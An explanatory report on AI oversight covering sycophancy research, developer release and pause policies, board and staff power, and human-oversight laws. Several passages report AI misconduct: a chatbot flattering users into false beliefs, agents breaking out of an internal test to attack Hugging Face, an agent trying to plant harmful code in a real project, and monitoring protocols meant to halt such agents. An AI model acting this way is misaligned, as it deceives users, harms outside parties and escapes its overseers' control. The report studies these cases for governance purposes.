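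Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, and to those where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They did so much less often than average where they had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Developers can therefore use ratings to find harm that users recognise, but training on them can also reward a model for harm that users don't notice.

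The AI's classifications were approximate. Over 95% were within one level of a person's, but the scale had only four levels. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The link also doesn't show that developers' full training methods encourage such conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest on 360 artificial prompts didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

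### Finding the careless raters

A developer might hope to solve this by removing unreliable ratings. It can't easily ask users the same question twice, as it can with paid trainers, so Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a different check. When the chatbot asks a user to choose between two answers, one comes from a stronger model, A, and the other from a weaker model, B. If people who read carefully choose A in a share μ of comparisons, a particular user's chance of choosing A is

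P(A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where η is her attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always reads carefully. With μ at 74%, a careful user would choose A about 37 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times. After only ten comparisons, the two are hard to tell apart, since a random clicker chooses A at least seven times in about 17% of cases.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 choices, and kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. A model trained on those users' choices beat the original model more often than a model trained on all 400 users' choices did, by one to six percentage points depending on the test. They haven't yet tried the method on real users.

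The method detects inattentive users but not a preference for flattery. If A flatters more than B and most users like that, a user who carefully picks B's blunter answers will look careless, just as a lone expert can look careless among paid trainers.

### What users can find that developers miss

Developers can learn much more from users' comments than from their clicks. A thumbs-down on the 60-day answer could mean that the customer disliked the tone, but "your fee schedule says 30 days" identifies the fault. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend asked two models to improve 1,000 answers that real users had criticised. According to an AI judge, the stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's comment and 70% without it. For the weaker model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

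An AI judge then compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the comment. When only the revision based on the comment had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. A developer that relies on AI judges could therefore discard corrections that its models can't work out for themselves. The figures for real conversations are uncertain because the judge agreed only modestly with a person about whether a problem was fixed. They agreed much more on answers in which the researchers had planted errors, and comments helped there too.

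Training a model on users' comments does not always improve it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that doing so improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Many comments also express personal preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a filter to find comments with a lesson that applies to everyone who asks the same question, and only 48% passed. The rest included requests such as making a pasta recipe vegan.

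Users can also investigate a suspicion together. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped photos for previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They tested it by posting tall images with one face at each end. Twitter had found no bias in its checks before launch, but its researchers ran new tests and found a small bias towards white people and a larger one towards women. In 2021, the company began showing most photos uncropped.

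Such suspicions aren't always right. In 2019, a software developer complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's card was 20 times his wife's, and others reported similar gaps. The couples had good reason to ask whether this was discrimination, but answering that required data on many applicants. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 and found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the lack of transparency.

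Some of the people a system harms never use it, so they can't rate it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested a man for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. He learned about the software only because officers mentioned it while questioning him. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on the basis of a face match alone. The settlement came more than four years after his arrest, whereas ChatGPT's users got their old model back in less than a week.

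Incident databases make such cases easier to find. The public AI Incident Database has accepted reports from anyone since 2020, and most of its entries are based on news stories. A bank could search it for failures of similar chatbots before launching its own. But the database can't show how often a system fails, because nobody counts the uses that went well. Developers also don't have to respond to entries.

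In the GPT-4o and Twitter cases, anyone could reproduce the fault, many people saw it at once, and the company had a simple remedy. None of this was true of an earlier sign at OpenAI. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The writers were delighted, and their conversations were private, so the emails didn't look like reports of a fault. They also came before the April update, which suggests restoring the previous version did not remove the whole problem. In October 2026, OpenAI was still trying to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*.

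The bank could make customers' reports easier to act on by adding a button that sends the conversation to someone who has the authority to correct the chatbot and must reply by a set date. After one complaint about the 60-day answer, that person could search the records for every customer who received it, including those who gave it a thumbs-up.

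## Who can stop an AI system from being built or released?

The bank can switch off its chatbot, but it cannot withdraw the underlying model, which many other companies may also be using. Only the developer, or somebody with power over it, can do that. The table lists who has some power over a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

| Governor | Lever | Can it stop a release? |
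|---|---|---|
| Safety teams and committees | Test the model, recommend delay or stronger safeguards | Only if the executives agree |
| Chief executive | Makes the final decision | Yes |
| Board or trust | Reviews decisions, replaces executives or directors | Yes, on paper |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Test or inspect, then report | No |
| Regulators | Demand documents, impose fines, sometimes order a withdrawal | Depends on the law |
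| Courts | Award damages, order a company to stop | Yes, if somebody sues and wins |

Regulators and courts have mostly acted on systems already in use. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks while OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, software that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. Both cases were about privacy. Developers decide almost entirely on their own whether to hold back an unreleased model because of what it might be able to do.

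### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat with no precedent. A release decision goes like this:

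1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee.
2. The group decides whether the model has reached High or Critical, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If the model has reached either level, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.
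5. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group is in a weak position because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. The framework says that the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, says that the company will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI judges what is acceptable, and it "may" consult outside experts but does not have to.

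Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still current in December 2026, sets out a process built around a Risk Report. The report covers all the company's public models and the riskiest of those it uses internally.

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees criticise the draft, and usually some trusted outsiders do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide on development and release.
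4. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that can appoint a majority of the directors.

The one exception is that the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so most releases don't get their own, but it promises to publish a separate analysis of any model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024.

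At both companies, executives make the decision with advice from the people who run the tests, but the boards' roles differ more. OpenAI's board may reverse a decision, but only if it notices that something is wrong. In Anthropic's exceptional case, nothing goes ahead until the board has seen the argument and agreed with it. This seems the better design, and it would be better still if it applied to every major release.

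OpenAI has also changed who does the first step. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and said that its research leaders for each risk all report to its head of safety. The two accounts agree on who does what, and differ mainly on whether those people still count as a team. Constantin worries that no single team now has an overall view of the risks.

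### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

Developers' safety policies often include conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic made a strict commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

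In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with conditional promises. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, which can do the work of all Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or are dramatically speeding up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clear that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
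| All competitors with such models can show strong protections | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak protections | Only to "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row probably describes the most likely situation in a race, and the promise is weakest there. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor reported an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

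Critics say Anthropic dropped a promise just as it began to matter. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February change. Over 1,000 people signed it within a week.

Part of the disagreement is about a quantity that nobody has measured. Suppose a pause removes a risk *r*, and a share *s* of the model's use moves to a rival whose model would create a risk *q* if it took over all of that use. The pause makes the world safer only if

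r > s × q

If the rival's model is three times as dangerous, the pause helps as long as less than a third of the use moves to it. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so there is no good evidence about *s*. The formula also leaves out the effect on other developers, who may be more willing to stop if they can rely on Anthropic to stop too. This is the strongest reason for a firm promise, because rivals can't rely on a company to stop if it reserves the right to continue.

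OpenAI has a similar clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI can relax its safeguards in this way only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

### Reviews that stopped something, and reviews that did not

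Both companies did stop work in 2026. In July, OpenAI said that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. Staff noticed because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, and they paused access while they wrote new tests.

In a more serious failure that summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

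OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and noted that the company's framework had committed it to pause at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released Astra that month.

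This is fairly good evidence that a written threshold can affect what a company does. But OpenAI also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update its rules before any model reached Critical, and the model reached that level before it had done so. On 18 August the company was still describing the update as future work.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including the British cybersecurity test in which its agent tried to get harmful code into a real project. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers had meanwhile signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,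 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, was more favourable in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), arguing that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay.

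Launch dates have taken priority over other reviews. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had squeezed the safety tests for the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a date set by the company's leaders, and that the company had sent launch party invitations before the tests were finished. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A year later, the company released its flattering GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts.

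In each of the 2026 cases, the company's leadership chose to stop, and the two big training pauses followed incidents outside the company. No public case shows a safety committee or a board stopping a release that the chief executive wanted. That may be partly because such cases stay private. OpenAI's board committee can halt a release, but when the Associated Press asked its chair, Zico Kolter, in November 2025 whether it had ever done so, he declined to say, citing confidentiality.

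### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, is the clearest test of a board's formal power. At the time, a nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal just before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. By Wednesday, OpenAI had announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had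 removed him were leaving the board.

A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the directors had acted within their discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct had not required his removal. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety. Toner, one of the four directors, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. *The Optimist* (2025), by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes one case in which Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved one.

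The dismissal failed because the company's value lay in employees who could leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. More employees might have accepted the decision if the directors had explained their reasons in detail and had a successor whom the staff trusted. A board that means to stop a valuable release would face much the same pressures and should prepare for them before it acts.

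OpenAI has since become a more conventional company, but the nonprofit still controls it. Not For Private Gain argues that the nonprofit kept full control only over the narrow area of safety, because the state attorneys general who reviewed the change secured safety commitments. The group wants the nonprofit to answer for the Hugging Face attack.

### Staff who object, and staff who leave

The 2023 letter also shows how much power employees have when nearly all of them agree, but an employee who objects alone has much less. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals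 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to review the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

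Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information was involved. Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, including details that would help an attacker. But an outside review depends on employees being willing to speak to the reviewers, and they will be more cautious if they don't know what they are allowed to say. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. It included procedures for discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Clear rules like these might have prevented the argument.

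David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a reasonable argument for leaving. Safety staff make a company's products more trustworthy and easier to sell, and their presence can reassure the public even when executives ignore their advice. People who leave can speak more freely and work for evaluators or regulators that badly need their knowledge.

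The case for staying is that employees have access to a model months before anyone else. Staff monitoring, for example, caught OpenAI's long-running model misbehaving. Departures can also weaken the work left behind. OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling highly advanced AI when the team's two leaders resigned in May 2024. The 1,100 signatures on the pacing letter mattered because the signatories were still employees. Some in the industry credited the letter with the August pauses, though the incidents alone could explain them.

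Whether to stay or resign probably depends on the job. Someone who can pause a training run, or whose findings reach the board, gives up a lot of influence by leaving. But if executives regularly overrule a person's reports, that person may do more good outside the company, especially if several colleagues leave together and explain why.

### What outsiders can require

The US government's main instrument is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Three states have gone further and passed laws.

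| Measure | What it requires of large developers | When | Can anyone block a release under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A safety team and an outside auditor | By 31 December 2026 | No, it is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report before each release, and incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration, a published framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | No, but the state can seek fines |
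| Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly independent audit | Audits from 2028 | No, it requires an audit, not approval |

New York came closest to a ban. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law requires disclosure instead.

SB 53 has more force than the table suggests, because a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published framework. If OpenAI deployed a model after finding the model's remaining risk unacceptable, California could take the company to court. However, developers write their own frameworks and can change them as long as they publish the changes and their reasons, which gives them a motive to promise less. The fines are also small. TensorFeed lists a maximum of $1 million per violation, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue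 above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more. It covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a reasonable belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. An evaluator such as METR is not on that list, so a conversation like the one Korbak described would probably not be protected. The law also doesn't protect most trainers, since they work for data companies or as contractors.

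Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it refuses. In the United States, lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

### Information, money and time

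Nearly everything these governors know comes from the company they govern. OpenAI's directors could not question the launch of ChatGPT because nobody had told them about it. Even an honest developer may not know how dangerous its model is. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an important threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that this conclusion was getting harder to support and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". A board member who read only the conclusion would miss that uncertainty.

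Anthropic reduces this dependence a little by showing its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. Its trust can also demand an outside review. Otherwise, Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important.

Financial incentives are harder to deal with. The chief executives of both companies and employees who hold shares gain from a successful release. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The company dropped it. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to keep people from raising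 safety concerns. Its outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and their organisations should not depend entirely on AI developers for work. The companies that signed the accord will choose and pay their own auditors, so the standards due in January would be more useful if they included a similar rule for auditors.

Time is short at every level. Anthropic sends a report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The comments can therefore arrive up to 37 days after the board and the trust receive the report, when the executives have usually made their decision. The company has said it wants to move the review earlier. Tight deadlines can also make the tests worse. Anthropic used to repeat its main tests every three months, but extended the interval to six after finding that the shorter one pushed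 its teams towards testing more often but less thoroughly.

New York allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. If the Hugging Face attack lasted 48 hours, the agents took about 350 actions an hour. At that rate, they would take about 25,000 more in 72 hours. The reporting deadline is meant to inform the state, so someone inside the company has to stop the attack.

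OpenAI's new monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An AI system could still take about 350 actions in that hour, but the rule favors stopping when staff are uncertain, which also helped the open-source maintainer. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

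A release process could follow the same principle by requiring somebody outside the product team to accept the evidence before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing the rules, and the review would not be independent if developers approved their own documentation.

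## What do laws that require a human in the loop achieve?

The laws on frontier developers mostly require documents about a model. Other laws apply later, when an organisation uses a system to decide something about a particular person. These laws require a human to make the decision, review it, or at least be able to override it.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collected 41 such laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others stress that the official using the software keeps her discretion, or require her input to be meaningful. In Canada, for example, a person must make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

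### A right not to face a purely automated decision

The best-known of these rules is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example.

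Article 22 makes exceptions if the organisation needs to automate the decision for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. A human can therefore be involved before the decision, in which case Article 22 does not apply, or afterwards at the person's request.

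Companies can easily avoid a law on "solely" automated decisions by hiring someone to approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines they adopted in 2018, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

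The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker.

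Chiodo and colleagues read the ruling as a finding about the lender's reviewer, who seemed to choose the outcome but looked only at the score, so a machine could have done the same. This describes the problem fairly, but the court held that the agency made the decision, and it set no test for reviewers. It also did not say how often a lender must depart from scores before it stops counting as drawing strongly on them. Counting departures would be a poor test anyway, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system also agrees with it most of the time.

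### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act has more detailed rules for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), this means overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system.

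The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out an extra rule for facial recognition and similar tools for identifying people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, even though a wrong match in these areas can do a great deal of harm.

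According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the human in the loop is. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for choosing that person, but it leaves open how much training is enough.

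Authority gives an overseer what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and competence and training should help with epistemic access. Support could mean shorter shifts, which would help with self-control. Neither article deals with the overseer's intentions, so a bank could give a well-trained clerk full authority and still pay her a bonus for every application she clears.

The rule on automation bias is weak too, because people who know about a bias may still act the same way. A warning about discrimination made no measurable difference to the recruiters and lenders in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment.

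Langer and colleagues describe a dilemma for anyone enforcing these rules. A checklist is a cheap way to confirm that a stop button and a training certificate exist, but it doesn't show that anyone would notice a fault. An experiment gives better evidence but costs more, and the result may not apply to another workplace. In such an experiment, an inspector could plant 50 wrong credit scores among a clerk's normal cases. If the clerk caught 40, her true detection rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. The inspector would also need to count how many correct scores the clerk rejected.

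No inspector has yet had to make this choice, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems shortly before the first were due to apply.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
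| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The main reasons for the delay were that countries had been slow to set up supervisory authorities and the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

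The high-risk rules also have a large exemption for older systems. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The provider can even keep selling new copies of the same model. A private lender could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without any duty under Article 26, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to its decisions.

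None of these rules would require anyone to check the bank chatbot's 60-day answer. A chatbot that answers questions about fees is not on the high-risk list, and a wrong statement about a deadline is not a decision about the customer.

### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers seldom state what they want the human to accomplish. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that this leads lawmakers into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the old practice of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A regulator sees that software handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them well, so she adds a person and expects the strengths of both. But that person's job may be mostly watching a screen for rare faults, which people do badly.

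Crootof and colleagues identify nine purposes that a human in the loop may serve. Only the first two in the table depend on the human noticing that something is wrong.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Does it depend on catching errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong outputs, fit them to unusual circumstances or offset bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Yes, but mainly serious failures |
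| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | No |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than a data record | No |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | No |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No |
| Warm body | Keep a job in human hands | No |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | No |

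A case from Michigan illustrates the corrective role. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for suspected fraud. MIDAS sent them questionnaires through online mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they did not answer, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

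Human review may have prevented many false accusations, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. When the state settled a lawsuit, it agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. If the reviewers did no better than before, 44 of every 100 accusations would still be wrong.

A person can succeed in one role and fail in another. Suppose a benefits officer listens to a claimant, reads her file and carefully explains why she must repay $2,000, but does not notice that the software has counted her income twice. The officer has still treated her with respect and given her reasons she can dispute. An analyst who deletes false accusations before anyone receives them corrects errors without hearing from the people concerned. A rule that a trader must approve every high-speed trade would slow the market down even if she approved all of them.

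The roles can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, though the source of the data mattered far more to them. Adding a person might therefore make a decision more acceptable without improving it. If that person only invents a reason for what the software has already decided, the claimant gets a false explanation and may waste an appeal arguing against it.

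Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the person and the machine as one system, as governments already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Regulators would look at the design of the controls, the operator's training and workload, and the organisation around her. A law should also state which role she is meant to fill, since otherwise nobody can judge whether she has filled it.

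### Green's case against human oversight

Green objects that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the 41 policies expect of them. He therefore also argues that if reviewers do not work as a safeguard, their presence gives a false sense of security and lets governments adopt software that they should have rejected. The agency and the software company can then blame the reviewer when the software fails.

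A lot of evidence supports the first objection, including the experiments on radiologists and recruiters, but the objection is too sweeping if it means that reviewers never help. The endoscopists in Reverberi's study and the child welfare staff in Allegheny County could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

The second objection is harder to test, because we would need to know which systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised human review. The wording of the laws gives it some support. Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with human review, so an agency has a reason to provide a reviewer whether or not she catches any errors.

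Green does not want to remove people and leave the software to decide alone. He proposes institutional oversight in two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. It also presents evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned form of oversight works. If the system violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a reviewer does not make it acceptable.
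2. The agency publishes this justification, and may not use the system until the public has had a chance to review it and has approved it through a democratic process.

One good reply is that a human decision can be valuable even when it is no more accurate than an automated one. People may reasonably want to tell their story to someone who can understand it, especially when they could lose their home or freedom. Green partly agrees, since he thinks decisions involving ethical judgement or unusual circumstances need a person.

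But this argument supports a proper hearing more than it supports routine approval. With 500 hours of staff time, an agency could spend three minutes on each of 10,000 decisions, or an hour on each of 500 appeals. An hour-long appeal would probably help the person who makes it more than a three-minute review would, but appeals don't help people who never learn that they can appeal, such as the claimants in Michigan who did not see their questionnaires. An agency that relies on appeals therefore needs to make sure its notices arrive.

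Another reply is that most human oversight fails because of bad design, and that better design would improve it. An agency could give reviewers information the software lacks, send them only the uncertain cases, and tell them how earlier decisions turned out. This is compatible with Green's first stage, which would allow any form of oversight supported by evidence. The disagreement is about what should happen before that evidence exists. For decisions about prison, benefits or the custody of children, it seems right to require the agency to show that its safeguard works before it uses the system.

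Green's second stage is less convincing. Few members of the public will read a technical report on a benefits algorithm, and a majority may approve a system that treats a minority badly. Courts and specialist regulators would still have to protect the people who are outvoted.

Article 27 of the AI Act is something like a weak version of the first stage. It requires public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe their plans for human oversight. They must notify a regulator of the results, but nobody has to approve them. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire to simplify the task, "including through an automated tool". That should save deployers time, but it could turn the assessment into the kind of checklist that Langer and colleagues warn about.

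There is still little direct evidence of how well officials carry out the reviews these laws require. Because of the delay to the AI Act, inspectors have no results from 2025 or 2026 under Articles 14 and 26. Public authorities that use older systems have until August 2030 to comply.

Inspectors should check whether rejecting a tool's recommendation takes more work than accepting it. In 2024, the campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about IPIC, a tool that recommends which immigration cases British officials should pursue. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. Because of this extra work, even a conscientious official with full authority to override the tool may do so less often than she should. An agency could remove this bias by asking for a short reason either way.

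### The person who takes the blame

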